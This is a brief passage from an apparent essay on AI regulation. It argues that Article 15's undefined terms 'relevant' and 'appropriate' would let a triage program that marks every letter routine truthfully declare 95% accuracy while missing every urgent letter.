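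The wording might also permit a much worse declaration, in which the provider of the all-routine program truthfully declares an accuracy of 95%. A regulator could object that overall accuracy is not a relevant metric for triage, or that missing every urgent letter is not an appropriate level of accuracy, but Article 15 itself doesn't define "relevant" or "appropriate".
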